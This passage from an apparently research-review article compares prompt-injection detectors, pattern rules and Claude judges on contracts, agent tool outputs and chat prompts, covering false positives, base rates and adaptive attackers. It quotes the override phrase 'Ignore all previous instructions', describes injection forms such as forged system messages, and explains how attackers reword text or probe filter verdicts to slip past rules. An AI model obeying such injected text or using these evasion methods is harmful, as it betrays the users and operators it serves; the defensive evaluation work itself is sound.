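Trained detectors usually catch more attacks than pattern rules, as Corll's figures suggest, but the advantage depends on the kind of text. On legal contracts, eleven trained detectors struggled to outperform five regular expressions. On text that agents receive from their tools, the best of the trained detectors caught 82% of attacks in one test and all of them in another. A detector that did best in a third test caught almost none of the attacks in the test where the top result was 82%.

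### Eleven detectors and five rules on contracts

A company that has a language model review its contracts must give the model text written by the other side, which may want the model to overlook something, such as the lack of any promise about response times. Contracts are a hard test for any detector because they consist largely of legitimate instructions about what someone shall or shall not do.

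In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob of Ivo AI, a contract-review company, compare eleven trained detectors, five regular expressions and two LLM judges on 683 private contracts and 510 public ones. The trained detectors are small neural networks that anyone can download. Most read only 512 tokens at a time, so the researchers divided each contract into chunks and counted it as flagged if any chunk scored above 0.5, the detectors' default threshold. Half the contracts had 13 chunks or more, and each chunk is another chance for a false alarm. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of chunks at random would flag about 12% of contracts with 13 chunks.

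The researchers wrote nine attacks that direct an automated reviewer to reach, suppress or restrict a conclusion. Of the four that resemble attacks on chatbots, two open with the textbook command, one imitates a system message, and one forges the markers around the document. The other five read like contract language or a lawyer's drafting note. They inserted each attack into 60 contracts from each collection and compared each altered contract with its original.

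This pairing matters because some detectors' scores depend mostly on the contract. On the private collection, the contract explained 97.6% of the variation in ProtectAI v2's scores, and the inserted text explained almost none. Without the pairing, such a detector could look good or bad depending on which contracts received the attacks.

Inserting any text could raise a detector's score, so the researchers also inserted two harmless controls. One is an ordinary clause about sending notices, and the other asks any AI reviewer to include the agreement's effective date in its summary. A useful detector should flag the attacks but not the controls.

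| Detector | Clean private contracts flagged | Clean public contracts flagged | Attacks caught, private | Attacks caught, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five regular expressions | 0.29% | 0.00% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 38.0% | 31.5% |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 1.02% | 0.20% | 21.3% | 23.9% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.42% | 6.08% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
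| Wolf Defender | 4.98% | 4.12% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59% | 2.35% | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| TestSavant | 78.62% | 78.04% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| deepset | 91.36% | 100.00% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100.00% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

For the trained detectors, the false-flag column uses the default threshold, while the attacks-caught column uses a threshold set to give 1% false positives. The regular expressions have no threshold, so their figures describe the filter as it would run in practice.

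The regular expressions caught two of the nine attacks. These are almost certainly the two that open with "Ignore all previous instructions", since a rule that matches that sentence in one would match it in the other. No trained detector both caught more attacks and flagged fewer clean contracts. That test favours the rules, because a filter with almost no false flags is very hard to beat on both measures. A company that could accept 1% false positives would catch more attacks with Horizon Labs.

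The larger Prompt Guard 2 model did about as well as the five rules. When the researchers gave it the attacks without a surrounding contract, it flagged two of the four chatbot-style attacks and none of the five written in contract language. Those two are probably the same two that the rules caught.

The two detectors that flagged over 90% of contracts are weak evidence about trained detectors in general. Both date from 2023, and deepset's also wrongly flags other kinds of text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) left it out of a comparison because it flagged every excerpt from a sample of README files.

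### How much of this is phrase matching?

Heimann and colleagues built 504 sentences to find out which features raise a detector's score. Each sentence has one of six purposes, five harmful and one harmless. Some sentences address "you" and others address any AI system reviewing the agreement, and some use "must" while others use "shall". A third have no introduction, a third begin with "Ignore all previous instructions", and a third begin with a stock legal phrase. Each combination appears with seven contract topics. Comparing sentences that differ in only one feature shows how much that feature affects the score.

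Three detectors gave almost every sentence a score near 1, which left nothing to measure. The table shows the other eight detectors and the two LLM judges. The third column is the starting score plus the average rise from the textbook command.

| Detector | Average score without an introduction | With the textbook command | Harmful sentences flagged minus harmless ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 0.04 | 0.94 | −0.5 points |
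| Prompt Guard 2, small | 0.08 | 0.98 | +0.7 points |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.11 | 1.00 | +6.9 points |
| TestSavant | 0.13 | 0.99 | +13.6 points |
| PIGuard | 0.25 | 1.00 | +3.8 points |
| Wolf Defender | 0.37 | 1.00 | +27.9 points |
| Horizon Labs | 0.46 | 0.99 | −4.3 points |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.54 | 1.00 | +9.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (judge) | 0.86 | 0.96 | +94.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (judge) | 0.91 | 0.98 | +97.9 points |

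The command raised the eight detectors' scores by between 0.46 and 0.90, to final scores between 0.94 and 1.00. Detectors that started higher had less room to rise, so a smaller rise doesn't mean that a detector is less sensitive to the command.

A high score for the command is reasonable, since a contract should not contain it. But without the command, most detectors did poorly at telling harmful sentences from harmless ones. The last column gives the percentage of harmful sentences flagged minus the percentage of harmless ones, so a perfect detector would score 100 points. Only Wolf Defender scored above 14. Horizon Labs and the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged the harmless directive slightly more often than the harmful sentences.

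Other features had odd effects. Wolf Defender scored a directive 0.26 lower, on average, if it addressed an AI system instead of "you", even though, in a contract, an order to an AI reviewer is more suspicious. Beginning a sentence with "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof" raised ProtectAI v2's scores by 0.46, almost exactly as much as the textbook command raised them. Lawyers routinely use that phrase, which may help explain why the detector flagged about half of the clean contracts.

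The detectors' training data is a likely cause. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) examines language models fine-tuned to resist injections. Their training data consists mostly of explicit attacks, such as commands to ignore earlier messages, and the models learn to reject text because it contains a trigger word or appears in a certain position in the prompt. The paper studies the protected models themselves, not separate detectors, but a detector trained on similar examples could easily learn the same shortcuts.

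So most of these detectors have learned the phrases a developer would put in a pattern rule, and little else that helps on contracts. Some may cover those phrases less thoroughly than a good rule does. Heimann and colleagues had another language model write blunt override commands using the usual attack vocabulary, and six of the eleven detectors missed them.

Trained detectors can miss an attack in a long document even when they catch it on its own. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of the four chatbot-style attacks when it read them alone, but it flagged only 2% of the contracts that contained one of those three, because the surrounding legal text made the attacks harder to detect. Regular expressions don't have this problem, since they match a phrase just as well in a full chunk as in a single sentence.

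Horizon Labs is a partial exception. It flagged all four chatbot-style attacks on their own and 99% of the contracts that contained them, counting only contracts it hadn't flagged before the insertion. It also flagged two of the five attacks in contract language, and 54% of the contracts that contained those two. But it flagged 38% of the contracts with a harmless control, so much of that 54% may be due to the edit itself rather than the attack.

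### Claude as a judge

Heimann and colleagues prompted two Claude models to judge whether an instruction is aimed at an automated reader and what effect it would have. The smaller and cheaper Haiku 4.5 scored the altered contract above its original in about 97% to 98% of comparisons, and Opus 4.8 did so in all of them. Haiku also flagged the harmless request for the effective date at least 80% of the time, a mistake Opus avoided.

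The judges also caught some attacks that contain no instruction. Three further texts only claim that lawyers have already settled a question or that it is outside the review. The trained detectors almost never caught these. The cheaper model caught more of them than Opus did.

To save money, the researchers combined the two judges in a cascade. Haiku reads every contract, and Opus checks only what Haiku flags. The cascade can't catch anything Haiku misses, but it raises a false flag only when both models make the same mistake. On the private contracts, it caught 90.0% of the attacks and flagged no clean contracts or harmless requests. It cost 0.02 cents more per contract than Haiku alone, while Opus alone cost 6.5 times as much as the cascade. A cheaper alternative, which accepts Haiku's verdict only when Haiku reports at least 95% confidence, caught 84.4% of the attacks but still flagged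 65.0% of the harmless requests.

The cost figures come from clean contracts at list prices. Costs would rise if contracts often contained harmless notes to AI reviewers, because Haiku would send most of them to Opus. The researchers didn't measure how long the judges take.

The judges' false-positive rates are also less certain than they look. The paper reports 1.67% and 5.00% for Haiku on the private and public contracts, and zero for Opus on both. Haiku's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of contracts out of 683 and 510, but they match 1 and 3 out of 60. If the researchers tested the judges on only 60 clean contracts per collection, Opus's true rate could still be almost 5%.

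Another reason for caution is that the company has an interest in the results. Its researchers wrote the attacks, the judges' prompt and the test, and they present an LLM judge as the solution to the failures they found. But they published the attacks and the prompts, and anyone can repeat the tests on the public contracts. The gap between the judges' and the detectors' results is also much too large for small choices in the setup to explain.

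Judges do less well on web pages. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the newer Opus 5.5 flagged about 4% to 5% of harmless pages, the lowest rate among the leading models, depending on how the page's content reached the model. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection while doing a task, the same model had flagged the page when asked only to look for attacks. A separate check with the same model could therefore have stopped about three quarters of those attacks.

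### Fifteen detectors on tool outputs

Liu tested fifteen trained detectors on the text an agent's tools return, such as calendar entries, bank records and confirmation messages, which looks nothing like contracts or chat prompts. The agent benchmarks AgentDojo and τ-bench include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded the results, which gave a set of outputs known to be harmless.

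To create the attacks, Liu planted instructions in the data and ran the same calls again. Liu counted any output that differed from the clean version as injected. In AgentDojo, the instructions went into places such as calendar descriptions. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, they went into product names that a seller could have written. A third benchmark, BIPIA, contains attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

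These are the shares of attacks that some of the detectors caught at 1% false positives, with Heimann and colleagues' results for private contracts where they tested the same detector:

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Private contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 38.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | Not tested |
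| Prompt Guard 2, large | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 21.3% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | Not tested |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 4.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

PIGuard, the best detector on BIPIA, ranks thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo, so a team that chose it for its BIPIA result would get a poor detector for an agent. Across all the detectors, the rankings on these two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Even the rankings on the two agent benchmarks are only weakly correlated, at 0.28.

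The 1% false-positive requirement strongly affects these figures. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs in that test. One output it flagged with 100% confidence was a message confirming a password update. An agent needs several tool outputs to finish a task and may fail if the filter removes one of them. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's clean outputs, which would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks.

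False-positive rates were more consistent across benchmarks than recall. Detectors that often flagged harmless outputs in AgentDojo usually did so in τ-bench too, with a correlation of 0.67 between the rankings. But false-positive rates on ordinary prose did not reliably predict those on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs. Developers can easily measure a detector's false-positive rate before choosing it, since they need only harmless outputs from their own tools.

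Liu didn't test any pattern rules, so the study can't show directly that the detectors do better. A rough comparison is possible for AgentDojo, where Liu used three attack templates equally often. One template tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, so a single regular expression for that command should catch about a third of the attacks. Nine of the fifteen detectors caught a smaller share than that at 1% false positives. The other six caught 61% to 82%, so they would still do much better than the rule.

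Liu also tested two small language models as judges. Liu showed them the user's request along with each tool output and asked whether the text tries to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. They caught 54% to 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks but only 8% to 15% on BIPIA. Many BIPIA attacks only change the form of the answer, and the Qwen judge caught 1% of those. These results are weak evidence against judges in general, because Liu didn't try a broader question and the Claude judges in the contract study are much more capable models.

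### The form of the training data

PIGuard did well on BIPIA because it had been trained on similar examples. Its developers published the training data, and Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in it, complete with the surrounding emails, tables and code. None of the attacks used in the main test were among them, but those attacks came from the same collection and appeared in the same kinds of documents.

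PIGuard's training data includes 53 of the 62 attack instructions in the τ-bench test, but as short prompts without any tool output around them. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those with an attack it hadn't. The comparison is rough because only nine attacks were unfamiliar, but it gives no sign that training on the wording helped.

Horizon Labs trained its detector on instructions planted in documents and tool responses. The detector came first on both agent benchmarks, although Liu searched the relevant training sources and found no exact copies of attacks from any of the benchmarks. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that have the same form as its training inputs. The search could not find reworded copies, and only these two detectors have enough published data to check. The explanation still fits the contract results, where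 the Horizon Labs detector caught more attacks than any other but far fewer than it did in tool outputs.

The format of harmless text can also cause false positives. Each value in AgentDojo's outputs has a label, as in a database record. When Liu removed the labels, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and its recall hardly changed.

Further training on relevant documents can teach a detector a new shortcut. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which examines attacks hidden in ordinary passages, reports that further training made Prompt Guard 2 better at catching attacks in Wikipedia text but raised its false-positive rate on harmless Wikipedia passages from 0% to 47%. The rate stayed at 3% or less for other sources. The detector had apparently learned to treat Wikipedia's style as a sign of an attack.

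### Chat prompts and learned word lists

Trained detectors have their clearest advantage on chat prompts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran a small rule set and several trained detectors on the same 3,918 texts, about half of them attacks. The rules flagged no harmless texts but caught only 3.5% of the attacks. Three detectors that Shire and Kim trained themselves had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.97 to 0.99 out of 1.

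Both results exaggerate the difference. The three detectors were trained on texts from the same sources as the test set, and Shire and Kim intended the rules only as a lower bound. About 29% of the attacks in their data tell the model to ignore earlier instructions, so even a small set of rules targeting such instructions should have caught more than 3.5% of the attacks.

ProtectAI v2 is a fairer comparison because Shire and Kim used it as downloaded. It caught 85.8% of the attacks and, judging from its published scores, flagged about 5% of the ordinary harmless prompts. The same detector caught 0.5% of the attacks in AgentDojo and none in the private contracts at 1% false positives. The stricter threshold explains part of the difference, but a developer who saw only the chat results would not expect such low detection rates in the other tests.

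Shire and Kim also confirm that legal text causes false positives. Two of their own detectors flagged about 25% of harmless texts from European Court of Human Rights cases, compared with less than 1% of medical texts. For one of these detectors, the rate on legal texts varied widely between training runs.

In Akinrele and Gowda's comparison, the simplest trained model, which looks only at single words and word pairs, sometimes did best. The researchers trained it on 694 labelled texts and tested it on a hard set that combines prompt injections with NotInject's harmless prompts. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless texts:

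| Model | Hard injection set | Harmful requests and ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned words and word pairs | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| The same, with handwritten attack cues | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| DeBERTa | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The word model's success on the hard set isn't evidence for handwritten pattern rules. A typical pattern rule has only the attack phrases its author chose. The model also has weights for words that nobody would think to list, and some words can count as evidence that a text is harmless.

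The second row shows the results when Akinrele and Gowda gave the model such phrases, using handwritten cues for override commands, mentions of the system prompt and changes of role. The cues helped slightly on the harmful requests but lowered the score on the hard set from 0.81 to 0.62. The model had learned its weights for the cues from training data in which they were good evidence of an attack, and those weights caused errors on the hard set because harmless prompts there contained similar wording.

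The best model also depends on how many false positives an application can accept. At a 1% false positive rate on the hard set, DeBERTa caught 35% of attacks on average and the word model caught 23%, reversing their order in the table. But DeBERTa's result varied considerably between training runs, so its lead is uncertain. With the handwritten cues added, the word model caught about 1% of attacks.

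## Why do pattern filters flag harmless text?

A pattern rule matches wording, and the same wording can be an attack in one context and harmless in another. Which it is often depends on who wrote the text, whom it addresses and what the user asked for, but a filter that checks only the text lacks that information. False positives add up quickly because most applications receive far more harmless inputs than attacks.

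### How harmless text comes to match

Suppose an employee pastes a suspicious email into the company's assistant and asks whether it is genuine. The email contains an override command, so the filter blocks the question. On GitHub, about a third of the 116 false matches came from people quoting, discussing or testing attacks.

Akinrele and Gowda tried to allow for this in their rule library. A text that discusses prompt injection or system prompts loses 1.0 point, but only if it contains no override command, evasion attempt, harmful topic or risky tool instruction. The employee's message contains an override command, so it gets the full 3.6 points for that rule. Attackers could lower their scores by mentioning research if this condition didn't exist, but it limits the deduction to people who discuss attacks in general terms and excludes those who quote one.

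Ordinary English can also match by coincidence. The same library lists "act as" as a sign of a role change, and that phrase appears in "Can baking soda act as a raising agent?" It also matches "system:", which attackers use to imitate a developer's message, but a customer reporting a fault might well write "System: Windows 11". A single match only adds to a score in this library, but a filter that blocks on any match would reject both messages.

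Some harmless documents contain commands. A clinic might write to a patient, "Ignore previous instructions about fasting. You may eat breakfast before the scan." This message contains the textbook attack phrase "ignore previous instructions", but it addresses the patient, not a model. Manuals and contracts are also full of instructions to people. A draft system prompt is an even harder case, because it was written to direct a model, even if a developer pastes it into a chatbot to ask for improvements.

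Trained detectors also flag harmless text. In Rai's test on retrieved documents, Prompt Guard 1 caught 90.0% of the attacks but flagged 69.0% of the harmless records, which included documentation and how-to text. Rai's own detector reads the user's question together with the document, and it flagged 2.6% of the harmless records. The rate rose to 3.8% without the question and to 8.5% when Rai paired each document with a question from a different record. Knowing what the user wanted therefore prevents some false flags, but a pattern rule can't use that information.

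Program code often contains strings that look like disguised text. Akinrele and Gowda's library adds 2.8 points for a long run of hexadecimal digits or Base64-like characters, because an attacker may have used them to encode an instruction. Git, the tool that most programmers use to track changes, normally labels each change with 40 hexadecimal digits, and web pages often store small images as Base64.

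Filters that look for English keywords inside longer words can produce false matches in other languages. OWASP's sample code sends a message to a reviewer when it scores three points, and the German word "Systemadministrator" alone would score two because it contains "system" and "admin".

### NotInject, a test made of harmless prompts

Most test sets contain too few awkward harmless texts to reveal these problems. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIGuard*, therefore published NotInject's 339 harmless prompts. An earlier version of the paper, Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, describes how they built the set:

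1. They counted the words in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, and ranked each list by frequency.
2. For each word, they subtracted its rank among the attacks from its rank among the ordinary prompts. A word that ranked 50th in the attacks and 4,000th in the ordinary prompts would score 3,950, which makes it a likely trigger word.
3. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed irrelevant words. Three people with security expertise then rated how often the remaining words appear in attacks, and the researchers kept words with an average rating above 3 out of 5. This left 113.
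4. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences containing these words: 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three.
5. The model checked the sentences for anything resembling an attack, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

The prompts cover everyday questions, technical questions and fiction, and 84 of them are multilingual. Li and Liu give the example of a programmer asking whether to ignore a warning in some code. The detector ProtectAI v2 classified the question as an injection, and most of its attention weight, a measure of how strongly a model draws on each word, fell on "ignore".

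The table shows how often six detectors flagged harmless prompts. The last column is the average share of attacks caught in two other collections.

| Detector | One trigger word | Two | Three | Ordinary harmless prompts | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 97.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 92.9% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 23.9% | 52.2% | 54.0% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
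| GPT-4o (judge) | 4.4% | 14.2% | 21.2% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 8.8% | 10.6% | 18.6% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

Prompt Guard 1 and deepset flagged most ordinary prompts too, so their NotInject results are weak evidence about the effect of trigger words. ProtectAI v2 shows the effect more clearly, because its false positive rate more than doubled when prompts had two trigger words instead of one. But part of the increase from one word to three may come from the subject matter, since the set with one trigger word has 16 technical prompts and the set with three has 41.

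Li and Liu compare the detectors' accuracy on NotInject with the 50% expected from random guessing. This comparison isn't very useful, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that mainly looks for harmful content, flagged only one NotInject prompt, but it also missed most of the attacks.

PIGuard's own result on NotInject needs some caution, because its training data included very similar sentences. To reduce the detector's dependence on single words, the researchers ran every token in its vocabulary through the trained detector, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens, and the researchers retrained the detector from scratch with the new sentences included. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the sentences in NotInject, each around one, two or three suspicious words.

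NotInject is also a fairly easy test for pattern rules such as Munirathinam's, because the rules look for phrases and NotInject contains mostly isolated words. A filter can therefore do well on NotInject and still block the employee's email and the clinic's letter.

### Newer tests

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports NotInject results for several newer models that screen for unsafe text. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, and Google's ShieldGemma flagged none of the 339 prompts. IBM's Granite flagged 2 of the 113 prompts with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three. These rates are far lower than those of the 2023 and 2024 detectors. However, some of these newer models are mainly meant to detect harmful content, so, like Llama Guard 3, they may not respond to injections.

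Jailbreak filters can also flag harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on jailbreak detection, give the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A filter that searched for "shoplifting" would flag this question every time. They also tested seven existing detectors, none of them keyword filters, on harmless prompts with sensitive words from a collection called OR-Bench. Each detector was set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. Four flagged between 3% and 9% of the OR-Bench prompts, and the other three flagged 12%, 32% and 55%. The highest rate was for SelfDefend, which uses a language model to check each prompt, so even a detector that can consider meaning may flag a harmless prompt because of a word.

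In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) measure both missed attacks and false alarms, using generated examples that reflect the application's context. Their detector makes far fewer errors of both kinds on these examples, but they trained it on data from the same generator. Measuring both is still the right approach, since a detector can easily avoid one kind of error by making more of the other.

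### What happens when attacks are rare

A mediocre filter can look good in a test with about as many attacks as harmless texts. In Rai's test, for example, the regular-expression filter flagged 214 attacks and 44 harmless texts, a precision of 83%.

Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are attacks. With the same recall (68.8%) and false-positive rate (12.9%), the filter flags 688 attacks and about 128,900 harmless inputs, so only about one flagged input in 190 is an attack. There are more false positives than before because the filter now processes far more harmless text.

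A narrow rule that matches a few exact attack phrases would do much better on precision. The table adds two such rules, with recall and false-positive rates that are assumptions and not measurements:

| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless inputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rai's filter | 68.8% | 12.9% | 688 | About 128,900 | 0.5% |
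| Narrow rule (assumed) | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | About 1,000 | 17% |
| Very precise narrow rule (assumed) | 20% | 0.01% | 200 | About 100 | 67% |

Dividing a filter's recall by its false-positive rate gives the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of an attack. For Rai's filter the factor is about 5.3, so a flag raises the odds from 1:999 to only about 1:187. For the rule in the last row the factor is 2,000, which raises the odds to about 2:1, but this rule misses 800 of the 1,000 attacks, whereas Rai's filter misses 312.

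The false-positive rate and the share of attacks in this calculation are both uncertain. Rai's test had only 342 harmless records, so the filter's true false-positive rate on similar text could plausibly be from about 10% to 17%. Even at 10%, only one flag in 146 would be a real attack. The share of attacks matters just as much. Nakibly and Babo found one hidden attack per 3.3 million items on GitHub. If attacks were that rare, only about one in 1,650 flags from even the most precise rule in the table would be a real attack.

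A developer also needs a lot of harmless text to confirm a very low false-positive rate. As a rule of thumb, if a filter flags none of *n* harmless inputs, its true false-positive rate is probably below 3/*n*. A filter that flags none of NotInject's 339 prompts could therefore still have a rate of almost 0.9% on prompts of that kind. To show that a rule flags no more than 0.01% of harmless inputs, a developer would need to test it on about 30,000 of them and get no false flags.

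### Long documents

The rates above apply to one input at a time. They rise for documents that an application checks in chunks, like the contracts in Heimann and colleagues' test. If each harmless chunk has a probability *p* of a false flag, and the chunks are independent, the probability that a document with *n* chunks gets at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a rate of 1% and 13 chunks, this is 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%.

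| Chunks in the document | 1% per chunk | 0.1% per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 12.2% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |

To keep the false-positive rate for a 13-chunk document at 1%, the developer would need a rate of about 0.08% per chunk. False flags also add up when an agent reads many tool results in one task. With ten results and a 1% rate for each, nearly 10% of harmless tasks would include a false flag.

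Chunks of the same document share a subject and a style, so they are not independent. If each document triggered false flags in either every chunk or none, the false-flag rate per document would stay at 1%. If no document had more than one false flag, the rate would be 13%. Real filters should fall somewhere between these limits.

Extra length increases false flags much more than it improves recall. An attacker who plants one line usually affects only one chunk, so scanning the other chunks can produce false flags but can't help catch that line. Scanning the whole document at once doesn't solve this for a pattern rule, because a longer text still has more places where a phrase can match by accident.

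### Widening and narrowing the rules

When a developer adds a rule to a filter that flags any match, the filter still flags everything it did before and may flag more. Recall and the false-positive rate can therefore each rise or stay the same, but not fall.

Later rules also tend to flag more harmless messages for each new attack they catch, because the first rules usually cover the stock wording and the remaining attacks are closer to ordinary language. Suppose a filter's existing rules flag 300 attacks and 100 harmless messages, so 75% of its flags are right. A developer adds a looser rule that matches 200 attacks and 500 other harmless messages. The old rules had already caught 150 of those attacks, so the new rule adds only 50. Precision for the whole filter falls to 37%, and only 9% of the additional flags are right. The best way to judge a new rule is to look at the additional flags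 on their own.

Narrowing a rule can reduce false alarms but cause the filter to miss more attacks. A developer could let the clinic's letter through by requiring the override rule to match only when a word such as "assistant" or "model" appears nearby. The rule would then miss the attack on the translation app, because the command to ignore instructions and write a poem contains no such word. Exempting text in quotation marks would help people who quote attacks, but it would also exempt real attacks written in quotation marks.

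Li and Liu measured a similar exchange in a trained detector. When they added 435 attack examples in 17 formats, such as emails and tables, the share of attacks caught rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but the share of NotInject prompts flagged rose from 24.8% to 35.7%. They then varied the number of harmless sentences with suspicious words in the training data:

| Harmless sentences added | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
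|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

The first 500 sentences reduced both false flags and missed attacks, so a poorly trained detector can sometimes raise fewer false flags without missing more attacks. After that, each reduction in false flags came with more missed attacks. Li and Liu chose 1,000 sentences because that gave the best average on these tests, which is another reason to treat PIGuard's NotInject score as somewhat optimistic.

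Zhang and colleagues got a similar result when they retrained their seven detectors with harmless but sensitive prompts. All seven then flagged fewer such prompts, but six also caught fewer attacks. The exception was SelfDefend, whose false-positive rate on sensitive prompts fell from 55% to 26% while it still caught 99% of the attacks.

If a detector produces a score, a developer can also raise the threshold for blocking text. *PIGuard onnx*, one developer's conversion of PIGuard for use in other software, recommends blocking at 0.9 because the default of 0.5 blocks too much harmless text. This works only if attacks generally score higher than the harmless texts that the detector wrongly flags. Akinrele and Gowda tested ProtectAI v2 on 339 attacks and the 339 harmless NotInject prompts. With the threshold high enough to flag no more than 5% of the NotInject prompts, it caught one of the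 339 attacks.

### What a false alarm costs

When a filter blocks a harmless message, the user may not know which words to change, especially if the application gives only a generic refusal. The same people will also be blocked repeatedly, because a security analyst quotes attacks every day and a German system administrator can hardly avoid using their job title. Li and Liu cite medical diagnostic tools as a case where people need immediate, reliable access.

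When a filter wrongly blocks a tool result, the agent may stop, or it may continue with incomplete information, which is harder for the user to notice. Akinrele and Gowda warn that such errors can also spread to connected services.

Sending flagged inputs to human reviewers avoids blocking users automatically, but the reviewers then have to sort through the false alarms. In the example with 1,000,000 inputs, Rai's filter produces about 129,600 flags. At one minute each, they would take almost 2,160 hours to read, or a little over three hours for each attack found. More than half of reviewers would see no attack in their first 100 flags, and reviewers who rarely see one can easily start dismissing flags without reading them properly. If they dismissed half of the real attacks the filter flagged, the filter and reviewers together would stop 344 of the 1,000 attacks, even though the filter's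 recall would still be 68.8%.

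## What happens when the attacker adapts to the filter?

Attackers who can change their wording usually succeed more often than the attacks in a static test set. Only a few researchers have tested pattern rules or perplexity filters against such attackers. In the tests that report a detection rate, the filters caught 0% or 1% of the adapted attacks. In one large evaluation, a check of the model's output did much better than an input filter, mainly because the output check looked for exact strings that the defender knew in advance.

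### Why a static score is a best case

An adaptive attacker can send every attack on a static list and then try others, so a filter can't do better against this attacker than it did on the list. In the adaptive test in *BrowseSafe++*, a program first tries the injection already on the page and revises it only if it fails, so revising can only add successful attacks. The best case for Corll's 75 patterns was a recall of 14.1%.

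A high score can be misleading because the attacker needs only one success. If a filter catches 95 of the 100 attacks on a list, an attacker who can try all 100 will get five past it.

A fixed rule also gives the same result every time it checks the same text, so once an attacker finds a wording that passes, that wording will keep passing until someone changes the rule. It will also pass in every other application that uses the same rules. If the rules come from an open-source library, the attacker can search for that wording on a private copy without leaving any trace in the target's logs.

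An attacker can usually find a wording that gets past the filter quickly, because a rule set covers a limited number of wordings and the same request can be phrased in many more ways. The defender can add a rule for each new wording, but has to test every rule on harmless text, which is more work than rewording the attack.

A filter may catch a larger share of the stock phrases that site owners copy than of the attacks in a difficult static test, so its score on that test isn't an upper limit for all real traffic.

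### What the attacker knows

An attacker who plants text on a web page may know nothing about the filters that will scan it, but can still guess. In one competition, teams protected a secret in a model's system prompt and then tried to extract the other teams' secrets. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, report that participants often assumed, correctly, that other teams would build defences like their own. One winning team planned its attack around the words it expected filters to block.

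Other attackers can see the verdicts. A generic refusal like the one Ahmed and colleagues use hides the rule but still reveals that something matched, and an attacker who collects many refusals can work out roughly what the filter matches. A detector that returns a score reveals more, because the attacker can tell whether a change helped.

Munirathinam counters this kind of probing with a tracker that becomes stricter with a source after repeated near misses. In a test, ten inputs that scored just below the threshold made the tracker block a later, lower-scoring input from the same source. The same text can therefore pass at first and be blocked on a later attempt. The tracker works only if the application can tell that the attempts come from one source, and Munirathinam hasn't yet tested it against an attacker who tries to avoid it.

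The best-informed attackers know the filter's rules. Security researchers normally assume this because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret gets out, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption. Munirathinam assumes an attacker who has the source code, the thresholds and the published test results, but not the details of a particular installation, such as its canary words. This is realistic for an open-source filter. A company that writes its own rules and keeps them private makes the attacker's work harder, at least until the attacker has learned enough about the rules from the filter's verdicts.

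### Direct tests of rules and perplexity filters

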